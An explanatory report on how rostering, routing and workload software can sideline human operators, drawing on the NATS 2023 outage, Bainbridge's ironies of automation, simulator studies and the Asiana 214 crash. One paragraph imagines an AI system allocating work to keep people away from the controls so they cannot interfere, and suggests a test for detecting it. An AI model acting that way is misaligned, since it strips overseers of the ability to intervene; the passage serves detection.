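# How automated task allocation can move human operators away from the points where they could intervene

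## What a person needs in order to step in, and how work allocation changes it

Even where machines do most of the work, organisations that run hazardous or complicated equipment usually keep people in charge to watch the process and step in when something goes wrong. Whether those people can step in depends partly on who is assigned to each task, at what hour, and in which building. Managers and designers make many of these decisions, but organisations automate others with rostering software, routing rules and workload balancers. Any of these decisions can leave someone responsible for a process they can no longer stop in time.

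On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single flight plan for a journey from Los Angeles to Paris shut down the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and stopped too, all within about 20 seconds. NATS, the company that runs the air traffic control service, had an engineer on call who could do a full restart, but the engineer was at home, and nobody could do a full restart remotely.

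The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), produced by a panel that the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed to investigate, includes a timeline. Colleagues first contacted the engineer 34 minutes into the failure. Attempts at a remote fix failed, and the engineer reached the site after 3 hours and 15 minutes. By then flight restrictions had been in force for 47 minutes, and the controllers' stored flight data was due to run out at the four-hour mark. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

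Managers, not an algorithm, set the roster that kept the engineer at home. They based it mainly on planned maintenance, which stops on public holidays, even though air traffic continues. The roster was only part of the problem. The restart did not work when the engineer finally tried it, and the software's supplier had to find the cause. Staff did not bring the supplier in until more than four hours had passed.

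Task allocation means deciding which person or machine does a task, when and where. It is automated when software makes that decision. An intervention point is a moment and place at which a person can still stop, correct or take over a process before harm occurs. For the restart, a person had to be on site before the stored data ran out. Sidelining is a change in allocation, intended or not, that leaves a person responsible for a process but unable to intervene in it in time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can have the same result, giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it.

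### Five conditions for stepping in

To step in, a person must know the state of the system, be able to reach the control (on foot or by logging in), and have the authority, time and recent practice to use it, all at the same moment.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, divide the subject differently, into causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power roughly covers reach and authority. The five conditions omit fitting intentions because they concern whether a person could act, not whether the person would want to. This omission matters because allocation can also affect willingness. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting a machine's output quickly.

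An operator needs more than a display to know the state of the system. The usual term for this knowledge is situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises her definition as three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they are likely to do next. An operator might read that the level in a tank is rising, understand that the outlet is shut, and foresee an overflow in twenty minutes. An operator who only read the level would have no reason to act.

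Operators need time to build a picture of what a process is doing. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process. A scheduling program that minimises overlap between shifts would remove that time. A workload balancer that moves an operator between units through the day would cause a similar problem, because the operator would keep taking over processes without having followed what happened earlier. The organisation chart would not reveal either problem, since a qualified person would still be at the desk.

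Reach is easier to measure. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a method for judging whether a chemical plant has enough operators, after its inspectorate saw sites cutting their teams. The method, set out in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001), has assessors ask whether the control-room operator ever goes out into the plant, and for how long at most. They compare that figure with the shortest time in which an unrecoverable situation could develop. They also ask what happens if the operator is delayed or falls while out there. A dispatch program that assigns the nearest free worker to each field job could easily send the control-room operator away for too long by this test, unless someone had given the program that time limit.

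Automated allocation can send a task to someone who lacks the authority to act on it. At NATS, the design experts knew the systems better than the company's other engineers, but only the two less specialised grades could make changes to live equipment. A seemingly sensible rule that sent every difficult alarm straight to the best-informed expert would deliver it to someone who could not act on it alone. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A working stop button gives little more influence to a person who is not permitted to press it.

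The time condition is met if the person can notice, decide and act within the time the process allows. Allocation can increase the time the person needs without changing the time available, for example by giving one operator a second process to watch or by creating a long escalation chain, in which people ask others to decide or help. The CAA panel found that NATS engineers followed their escalation protocol and, as a result, did not ask the design expert for help for more than three hours.

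Practice is the slowest to disappear and probably the easiest to overlook. If software gives each job to whoever does it fastest, that worker gets faster while the stand-in never touches the controls, even though the stand-in's certificate remains valid. One remedy, included in Brabazon and Conlin's scale for rating training, is to require anyone who covers for the control-room operator to spend a minimum amount of time each month doing that job.

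British regulators already treat such changes as a safety matter. The HSE's *Human factors* page lists the 2001 method as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change. *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* (2023), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines staffing levels by how many suitable people there are, where they are and when. ONR expects nuclear operators to control any reorganisation that may affect safety. Rules of this kind are written for discrete changes that one person proposes and another reviews, so they are hard to apply to a roster that software recalculates every hour.

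### Why checking each condition separately misleads

Suppose an auditor finds that each of the five conditions holds 90% of the time in one operator's job. If the conditions fail independently, all five hold together only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In a plant that runs around the clock, the operator would be unable to step in for nearly ten hours a day. For all five to hold together 90% of the time, each would have to hold about 98% of the time.

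The assumption that the five conditions are independent is often a poor one. Their separate percentages allow a combined figure anywhere from 50%, if their failures never overlapped, to 90%, if they always failed together. Finding the actual figure requires checking all five conditions over the same hours.

A condition for stepping in that fails at random does less harm than one that fails when trouble is likely or help is far away. Under the NATS roster, the specialist was not on site on a day that airlines and airports described as one of the busiest of the year for passengers.

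Auditors can make a related mistake by counting the conditions as met when different people meet them. On the day of the NATS failure, there was someone with the knowledge, someone with the permission and someone in the building, but for much of the morning no one person met all three conditions. An expert can talk a colleague through the repair by telephone, but the time spent on the call counts against the time condition. The useful measure is therefore intervention coverage, the share of operating hours in which at least one person meets every condition.

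### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's 1983 paper is the best-known account of how automation weakens the people who are supposed to back it up. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. The paper reports no new experiments and draws its conclusions from existing findings.

A designer may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system by automating everything that can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could think how to automate, often with little support for doing them. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

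Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become inexperienced at manual control. Such an operator can overcorrect, making the process swing around its target, and then have trouble telling whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Something is probably already wrong with the process when an operator has to take over, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be neither.

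Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People recall knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they develop the knowledge needed for diagnosis only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on operators who had gained their skills through manual control, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Operators also lack the up-to-date picture of the plant described above, so they must make their first decisions with very little information.

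Bainbridge argued that operators cannot be relied on to just watch and call for help, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

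An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. But the operator cannot verify in real time a decision that the computer makes faster and from more variables, and can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that automation, paradoxically, gives the operator a task that only someone in active control could do. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need intervention, may therefore require the greatest investment in operator training.

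*The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats Bainbridge's point that a monitor without skill would not know what to look for. But her half-hour limit seems too sweeping to apply to all oversight. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and they describe the research overall as mixed. Bainbridge explains how people lose knowledge, practice and time, but the operator in her paper is generally still in the control room with permission to act. Schedules and routing rules can also take away an operator's reach and authority.

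### Dividing tasks between people and machines

Engineers used to decide what to automate by comparing what people do well with what machines do well, then giving each task to the better performer. The comparison is known as a Fitts list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. Bainbridge and several contemporaries objected that this method treats tasks as separate, when automating one changes the tasks that remain. An operator who adjusts a valve every few minutes will notice odd behaviour in the readings used for that job. Once a controller takes over the valve, the operator still has to respond to faults, but this is harder because they no longer work with those readings regularly.

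*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) describes how a fully automated task becomes an additional monitoring task for the person who used to perform it. Automation can still help, and pilots in Hancock's simulator experiment flew more accurately when a computer took over part of their work. But judging a transfer by the transferred task alone leaves out its effect on the operator's other work.

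The division of work between person and machine can be static or dynamic. In static allocation, a designer fixes it in advance, for instance by having an autopilot hold altitude while the pilot steers left and right. In dynamic allocation, it changes during operation. Bainbridge describes an early version that Chu and Rouse built in 1979. Their computer took over decisions when the operator had one other task waiting during manual control, or three during autopilot control.

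Static and dynamic allocation tend to sideline people in different ways. Static allocation permanently removes a task from the operator, who gets out of practice over months or years. Dynamic allocation may preserve practice but disrupts the operator's understanding of the current state, and Hancock notes that every handover has a drawback. It can also make it unclear who is responsible for what. Bainbridge relays a warning that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, or they will face the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who does what.

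### Where sidelining comes from

Operators are often sidelined unintentionally, as a by-product of optimising something else. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) attributed one common style of automated control design to the wish to save money on staff. Designers gave the computer most of the work, and the operators ended up as monitors. The NATS roster is another example. NATS told the CAA panel that keeping such engineers on site at all times would take 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. The panel accepted that year-round cover might not be worth that much, but saw a case for it in the busy summer months.

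Designers sometimes exclude operators deliberately, and this can be the right choice. Bainbridge thought that failures which unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, because no operator could help. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. A designer who removes operators on these grounds ought to remove their responsibility for the outcome too, because operators are sidelined when they remain responsible for outcomes they can no longer change.

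An AI system might also assign work to keep people away from the controls so that they can't interfere. To a worker, this could look exactly like a cost-saving roster. One way to tell the two apart would be to add a rule that protects the intervention point and see how the system responds. An ordinary optimiser would follow the rule even if the roster then cost more, although it might still produce a new gap that the rule didn't cover. A system trying to avoid interference would probably keep finding other ways to keep people away, so a persistent pattern of gaps would be more worrying than a single new one, which would prove little. The documented cases from cockpits, control rooms and workplaces mainly concern by-products of task allocation and deliberate choices by designers.

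## Experiments on monitoring after a task is given to automation

Since Bainbridge's paper, human factors researchers have used simulators to test whether people who only watch a machine become worse at taking over from it. In a typical experiment, participants share a task with a computer, the computer fails, and the researchers measure how soon the participants notice or how well they cope alone. Participants have working controls and permission to use them, so the results concern knowledge, time and practice rather than access to the controls or authority to use them. Most experiments used static allocation, and a few used dynamic allocation.

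### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field. After the program failed, participants made decisions more slowly, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. Researchers call people "out of the loop" when they have stopped doing a task and are slow or unable to take it back. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

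Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. A driver who picks a route has to work out how each road closure affects the journey, while one who watches a program pick it can see the same closures without working anything out. If this explanation is right, a better display would probably help only a little, since the driver already has the information.

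Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a control task more finely, into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty participants worked under several splits of these jobs between person and computer. Automating the last job helped most while everything worked, but when the automation failed, people recovered worse if the computer had been doing that job. Carrying out decisions seems to keep people ready to take over, though a designer would probably automate it early because it looks like the least thoughtful part of the work.

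*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes two later experiments with students that point the same way. In one, by Lorenz and colleagues, a fault-management program helped students run an environmental control system. At its lowest setting, the program guided the students' search for a fault. At the middle setting, it diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do, and at the highest, it also carried out the recommendation unless the student objected within 45 seconds. In a tenth of the trials, the program gave no help. Students who had worked at the middle and highest settings did worse in those trials, while students at the lowest setting performed more consistently. This was partly because students sampled information differently when the program did more of the work.

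The other experiment, by Manzey and colleagues, used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Students performed better with any automation than by hand, and better still with more of it. But they also accepted wrong suggestions about half the time, whichever kind of automation they had. There was some evidence that they lost manual skill, but only at the highest setting, where the program carried out the repair once the student approved it.

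An organisation that compared these settings while the automation was working normally would choose the most automated one, and would discover the drawbacks of that choice only when the automation failed.

### Handing the task back for ten minutes

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) changed the allocation partway through an experiment to see whether people who had stopped monitoring well would start again. Participants worked on a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. They managed the fuel and did a tracking task, which needs continual small corrections, while software monitored the engine instruments. The software sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participants then had to catch.

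Parasuraman and colleagues tested two rules for returning an automated engine-monitoring task to participants. In the middle of the second session, after 40 minutes of automation, the simulation gave the task back to some participants for 10 minutes and then took it over again. Under the model-based rule, everyone in the group received the task at the same time, regardless of individual performance, based on a general prediction that people would be monitoring poorly by then. Under the performance-based rule, participants received the task only if their own detection of failures had fallen below a set standard. In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated for all 90 minutes.

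All groups caught few of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both groups whose task allocation changed caught significantly more. This is the most direct evidence that allocation can restore a person's monitoring as well as weaken it.

The detection rates come from two earlier papers by the same team on the same design, which Morrison (1993) collected for the US Navy in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*. Eighteen non-pilots took part in three groups. They detected about 35% of the failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the two groups that had followed a rule for handing the task back averaged about 62%. In the first 10 minutes after the software took over again, those groups detected about 60%, compared with roughly 30% for the control group.

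In an earlier experiment by the team, participants caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the engine manually, but only about 32% when they were backing up the software. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Ten minutes of manual work therefore seems to have reversed around two-thirds of the drop in detection under automation, although this compares different groups of people. Participants who did the manual work still missed nearly four in ten malfunctions, and their advantage shrank over the rest of the experiment.

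The two rules produced about the same benefit, but this may be weak evidence about which is better. The performance-based rule returned the task to participants whose detection rate was below 57%. Participants were averaging about 35%, so most of that group probably got the task back, as everyone did under the model-based rule. The rules would differ more in a workforce where some operators were still monitoring well and others were not.

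It is also unclear why the 10 minutes helped. Participants may have relearned what a malfunction looked like on the instruments, or noticed how common malfunctions were. They may also have just benefited from a change of routine, which can't be ruled out because the control group had no comparable interruption. The reason matters when designing a roster. If people mainly need a reminder that the software misses things, a regular report of its misses might do nearly as well as giving the task back, and would take much less effort.

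In a follow-up, the team gave the monitoring task back twice, after 40 minutes and again after 70. Detection was significantly better after these returns than before, which suggests that regular returns could keep people monitoring for longer than a single return would. The team expected that organisations that require higher detection rates would need their operators to do the task themselves more often.

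### How often to switch, and in which direction

Returning tasks to people too often also causes problems. In one experiment in Morrison's collection, 24 non-pilots alternated between manual and automated work in 10-minute blocks, and they did no worse when a task came back to them. In another, the tracking task stayed automated for only two minutes after someone switched it to automation, and participants went through 3 to 10 switches in a 20-minute session. Their performance fell as the number of switches rose.

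The same experiment tested whether it matters who decides when to automate the tracking task. In some sessions the participants decided, and in others the computer did. The computer copied another participant's timing to keep the number of switches equal, and it displayed a warning before each switch. Early analysis showed a slightly smaller loss in performance when participants were in charge. A further experiment let some participants refuse to take a task back, but it had so far shown no clear advantage when the team reported it.

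So the useful range lies somewhere between two-minute switches and leaving a task with the software indefinitely, but the research doesn't narrow it much further. O'Hara and Higgins found no evidence on how long an arrangement should last before software changes it again. They also warned about measures that hover around a threshold. For example, if an operator's score drifts just above and below 57%, the software could keep passing the task back and forth. Taylor and colleagues, whose work the review covers, suggested waiting briefly to check that a change in conditions persists before reallocating a task.

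Much of the research on adaptive automation (dynamic task allocation by software) studies moving work in the opposite direction. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had participants supervise simulated air and ground vehicles on a reconnaissance mission. Their tasks included identifying targets and noticing when a symbol moved on a map. In one condition, software took over target recognition only if a participant was missing too many of the map changes. Participants noticed more changes and had a lower workload in this condition than when the software always did target recognition.

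When participants missed things, the performance-based rule gave them a task in the 1996 experiment and took one away in the 2009 experiment. Both changes worked, presumably because the participants were missing things for different reasons. The engine monitors had too little to do with the engine, while the vehicle supervisors had too much to do overall. A workload balancer that only counts missed events could not distinguish these situations, so it might relieve a disengaged operator of the one task that still kept them involved in the process.

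There is little evidence that adaptive allocation helps operators handle automation failures. O'Hara and Higgins found that it generally improved performance in normal operation, but the 1996 study was the only one they found that tested its effect on handling failures. They put the improvement in monitoring at about 66%, which is roughly consistent with the 1993 figures. Several of the other experiments compared adaptive automation only with fully manual work, so any benefit might have come from having automation at all. In one study by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, switching tasks made performance worse when participants were already busy, which is when a workload balancer would be most likely to make a switch.

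One result in the review supports rotation over a longer period. Ryser trained operators on a simulated methanol plant, some mostly by hand, some mostly with high automation, and some with an amount that varied between trials. The last group understood the automation's role better than the others. The allocation did not change during a trial, so an ordinary training schedule could provide the same variety without adaptive software.

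### The dispute over expert operators

Most of these participants were students or other novices working on simplified systems. Licensed operators have years of training, work in crews and know how their equipment tends to fail, so they may not lose track of a process as easily.

In the early flight experiments in Morrison's collection, eight experienced pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when monitoring by hand and about 55% when backing up the software. This drop of 15 percentage points compares with more than 40 for the non-pilots in the earlier experiment. Pilots also monitored better after a 10-minute return to manual work. This is a small piece of evidence that experience reduced the problem without removing it, but the pilots were using an unfamiliar laboratory simulation, where much of their expertise may not have applied.

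In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues statistically combined 18 studies that varied the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task a machine does. More automation went with better performance and lower workload while the automation worked, but with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

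Wickens and colleagues suggested that designers consider the chance of a failure when weighing this trade-off. If automation fails once in 1,000 uses, extra automation is worth having on average unless a failure does about 1,000 times as much harm as a normal use does good. A failure in a program that schedules deliveries usually won't do that much harm, but a failure in a chemical plant easily could. An average taken over a few uneventful years at the plant would not include such a failure.

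Wickens and colleagues acknowledged an important gap in their meta-analysis. It lacked studies of real operators in complex working environments because few such data existed when they gathered the studies in 2013.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning study automation in nuclear control rooms. Their paper *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists a series of simulator studies from 1997 to 2004, most of them at the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme in Norway. In a reply to another researcher, they wrote that twenty years of realistic simulator work had led them to prefer building knowledge from such experiments over relying on models whose predictions they doubted.

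Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the plant and its control room. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system manually and with three increasing degrees of automation, provided by a computerised procedure system, and had to deal with a relief valve that failed to close. The lumberjack effect predicts that situation awareness falls as automation increases, but it rose. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

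Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives bad advice. Their most important objection was that the valve stuck while the procedure system went on working, and a good system might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The objection is fair, and it limits what the experiment shows about the lumberjack effect. Still, someone responsible for a plant has to step in when a valve sticks, whether or not the software is at fault, and the study gives some reason to think that more automated procedures need not make licensed crews worse at this.

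The two sides also disagreed about what the study had measured. Jamieson and Skraaning assessed situation awareness by asking operators how important various plant readings were. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed, which the operator needs to know before intervening. The scores may therefore have risen because operators better understood how the plant works, which is useful but not sufficient for intervening.

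With more automation, the crews reported more problems from being out of the loop, which fitted the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these self-ratings little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because the questions addressed the disputed effect most directly. People can misjudge their own performance in either direction, so the ratings are a warning sign but do not show that the crews would have failed.

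Another weakness is that the study had only eight crews. By a standard power calculation, comparing two conditions with eight crews gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews, which would be a very large effect. The study could easily have missed a moderate decline in failure handling. The small sample does not explain away the rise in situation awareness, however, because the study did detect that. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation had brought the usual benefits that are supposed to accompany poorer failure handling.

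The argument resumed in 2024, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published 15 commentaries on a new article by the two nuclear researchers about how automation fails. One critic repeated most of the earlier objections but accepted that the stuck valve was typical of many real failures. The critic also noted that a valve stayed open in every scenario, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first, and that they had no competing tasks to distract them from the procedure. The nuclear researchers answered that nobody had a sufficiently validated measure of situation awareness for process control, so the same complaint could be made about any study in their field.

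There was more agreement about the failures used in experiments. In many laboratory studies, automation misses events at random and at a fixed rate, as the engine software did. Experienced operators often learn when their equipment is unreliable and watch it more closely under those conditions. Random failures have no pattern to learn, so laboratory results may exaggerate how badly experts monitor. The results may also understate the problem, because laboratory studies usually include several failures in one session. People often miss the first failure of a reliable system and do better on later ones, but an operator in a real control room may face only one.

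The evidence for the lumberjack effect is therefore fairly strong for novices on simplified tasks but unsettled for expert crews. Jamieson and Skraaning's results are a good reason not to assume that licensed operators will show the same drop in detection as students, but they are too limited to show that licensed operators are safe from the effect. An organisation planning to automate more of a control room would have to test its own crews.

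A better experiment would have the assistant itself fail once, without warning, after working well for a long time, and would ask the crew about the state of the plant just before the failure. It would be expensive, because each crew could provide only one unexpected failure. Accident reports are the main alternative for now, and Wickens and colleagues note that in aviation they often point to lost situation awareness. These reports cover only the occasions when something went wrong, so they cannot show how much automation raises the risk, but they can show in detail how a trained crew lost track of what its automation was doing.

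## Cockpit automation that changes who controls the aircraft: Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flying from Seoul as Asiana Airlines Flight 214 slowed too much on its approach to San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. Three pilots were in the cockpit, and the controls worked. More than a minute before impact, the software that had been holding the aircraft's speed stopped doing so, and none of the pilots noticed.

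### How a mode changes without a command

A mode is a setting that determines what an automatic system controls and how it responds to inputs. A car's simple cruise control has an engaged mode, which adjusts the engine to hold a speed, and a standby mode, which leaves the engine to the driver. Pressing the brake switches it to standby, even though the driver only meant to slow down. An airliner has many more modes, divided between the autopilot, which steers the aircraft up, down and sideways, and the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust. Either one can hold the speed, so a pilot has to know which mode each is in. Researchers use the term "mode awareness" for knowing which modes are active and what they will make the aircraft do next.

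*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws together several years of research on airline pilots. It describes indirect mode changes, in which a system changes its own status because of its internal logic, the conditions it senses or how it interprets a pilot's action. Such a change can lead to an automation surprise, in which the automation acts, or stops acting, in a way its operator did not expect. Pilots describing these incidents asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that and how they had got into that mode.

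Woods and Sarter found that crews generally noticed they had misunderstood the automation from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through an altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays that name the modes. By then there may be little time to recover. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, pilots did not fully understand it, and the displays gave weak feedback.

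The researchers watched crews fly whole simulated flights and saw a variety of problems that they could link to the automation's design and to training. Similar problems occurred occasionally on real flights and usually did no harm, because pilots had developed workarounds or avoided the troublesome features. A good accident record is therefore weak evidence that pilots find the modes easy to follow.

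### The mode changes on Flight 214

The pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 of them were on real 777 flights, and he was still training on the type. The pilot monitoring him was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer watched from a seat behind them. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. Outside a simulator, the trainee had never flown a visual approach in a 777 without that signal, and he told investigators he found the approach very stressful.

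In *Mismanaged Descent*, Lacagnina (2014) traces the mode changes using the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). At 6,300 feet the autopilot was in "flight level change speed" mode, in which it holds the selected speed by raising or lowering the nose. The autothrottle was in HOLD mode, which leaves the thrust levers where they are until a pilot moves them. HOLD was harmless at this point because the autopilot was maintaining the speed.

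Air traffic control then asked the crew to fly at 180 knots until five nautical miles from the airport. When the trainee selected the lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down, which made the descent shallower and left the aircraft too high. At 4,300 feet he switched the autopilot to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent, and the autothrottle to one that holds speed by adjusting thrust. But the rate he chose was too low, and about five miles out the aircraft was still 450 feet above the published height for that point. He also set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing.

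Less than a minute later, he selected flight level change again, expecting it to bring the aircraft down faster. The aircraft was well below the 3,000 feet he had just set, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD.

HOLD no longer meant what it had at 6,300 feet, because the autopilot was now off. No automatic system was holding the speed, so the trainee had to do it himself with the levers. He believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would go back to maintaining the selected speed. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports two NTSB investigators' account that he also expected protection from the 777's "wake-up" feature. This feature could engage the autothrottle if the aircraft became too slow, but it did not work in HOLD.

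The mode display highlighted the change for 10 seconds, but all three pilots missed it. The airline's procedures required the trainee to call out his selection of flight level change, but he had not done so, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps.

Another indirect mode change could have prevented the accident. With the autopilot off, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed-holding mode if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. The instructor loosely followed an informal Asiana practice of turning both off and then turning his own back on, but the two were never off at the same moment, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation to its board, the 777 operating and training manuals did not mention that turning off both flight directors could change the autothrottle's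 mode in this way.

### The last 82 seconds

The table combines events from the accident investigation with early flight-recorder figures from AeroInside's *Asiana B772 at San Francisco on Jul 6th 2013* and Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*. The final report gives slightly different figures for some moments.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
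|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1,600 | – | The trainee disconnects the autopilot |
| 73 | 1,400 | 170 | |
| 54 | 1,000 | 149 | |
| 34 | 500 | 134 | The aircraft reaches the airline's checkpoint for a stable approach |
| 16 | 200 | 118 | The crew become aware that they are low and slow at about this height |
| 8 | 125 | 112 | The instructor pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 3 | – | 103 | The aircraft reaches its lowest speed, with the engines at about half power |
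| 1.5 | – | – | A pilot calls for a go-around |

According to the final report, the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots when it reached 500 feet. A pilot who glanced at the speed then would have had no reason to doubt the autothrottle, although the speed was falling quickly. But there were other signs of trouble, because the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed only about 700. Under Asiana's procedures, the crew should have started a go-around, adding thrust and climbing away for another attempt. They continued the approach instead, which was not unusual. Industry figures cited by the NTSB show that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing.

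A few seconds later the instructor said, "It's low." The trainee apparently thought this referred only to the aircraft's height. He still expected the autothrottle to supply the thrust, so he pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. The investigators estimated that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee at least 24.

The NTSB concluded in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) that the crew knew they were low and slow at about 200 feet but did not begin a go-around until they were below 100 feet. According to the NTSB's presentation to its board, the instructor called "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added thrust. The stall warning activated at 39 feet, and the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

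The crew also could not make full use of the last eight seconds, because the engines took about five of them to go from idle to half power. If a pilot had been deliberately holding the speed, the engines would already have been near the power needed for the approach and could have responded sooner. A low-speed alert went off at about 120 knots, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight, where crews have more height and time to recover. The NTSB wanted an alert for the approach that took account of speed, height and engine response time.

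### Why working controls were not enough

Boeing's designers had written the rule that moving the levers by hand in this mode puts the autothrottle into HOLD. When the trainee did so while trying to stop a climb, the software left the trainee to hold the speed, though nobody in the cockpit had decided that. This was automated task allocation within seconds, and it returned a task to a person, whereas most automation takes tasks away. In the simulator experiments on engine monitoring, handing a task back improved people's attention to it, but people can't benefit from a handover they don't notice.

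Of the five conditions for stepping in, reach was met, since both pilots had thrust levers beside them. They mainly lacked knowledge of what the aircraft was doing. They believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they paid less attention to the speed, and other tasks occupied them. Fatigue after the overnight flight probably made this worse.

The investigators also found that, although the instructor was in command, each pilot believed the other was responsible for starting a go-around. They thought inconsistent company policies on who could order one might have contributed.

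Practice in manual flying also mattered. Pilots normally trim an aircraft, adjusting it so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. The trainee did not trim after disconnecting the autopilot, possibly because he had come from an Airbus that he did not have to trim by hand. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the correct approach speed, so he was less likely to feel the few extra pounds needed as the aircraft slowed. Asiana's policy encouraged full use of automation, and its crews usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that with more manual flying in training, the trainee would most likely have trimmed better, noticed the loss of speed and added power.

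### Who was to blame

The NTSB found that the crew probably caused the crash by mismanaging the descent, unintentionally deactivating automatic speed control, monitoring the speed inadequately and starting the go-around too late. It also listed five contributing factors. The first was the complexity of the autothrottle, autopilot and flight director systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The others were poor communication about the automation, inadequate training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

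Boeing told the NTSB that all the aircraft's systems were functioning as expected and did not contribute to the accident, GeekWire reported. Boeing blamed the crew for failing to monitor and control the speed, thrust and glide path. Asiana conceded that its pilots had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had reasonably relied on the autothrottle and that Boeing should have designed it to maintain the speed in HOLD mode.

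The dispute was about the autothrottle's design. Wings Magazine pointed out that the board had never said the autothrottle failed to perform as designed, only that its design could leave a crew unsure whether it was controlling the speed. Woods and Sarter had noted in 1998 that designers often responded to such incidents by saying that the system had "performed as designed", which can be true without showing that the design was good.

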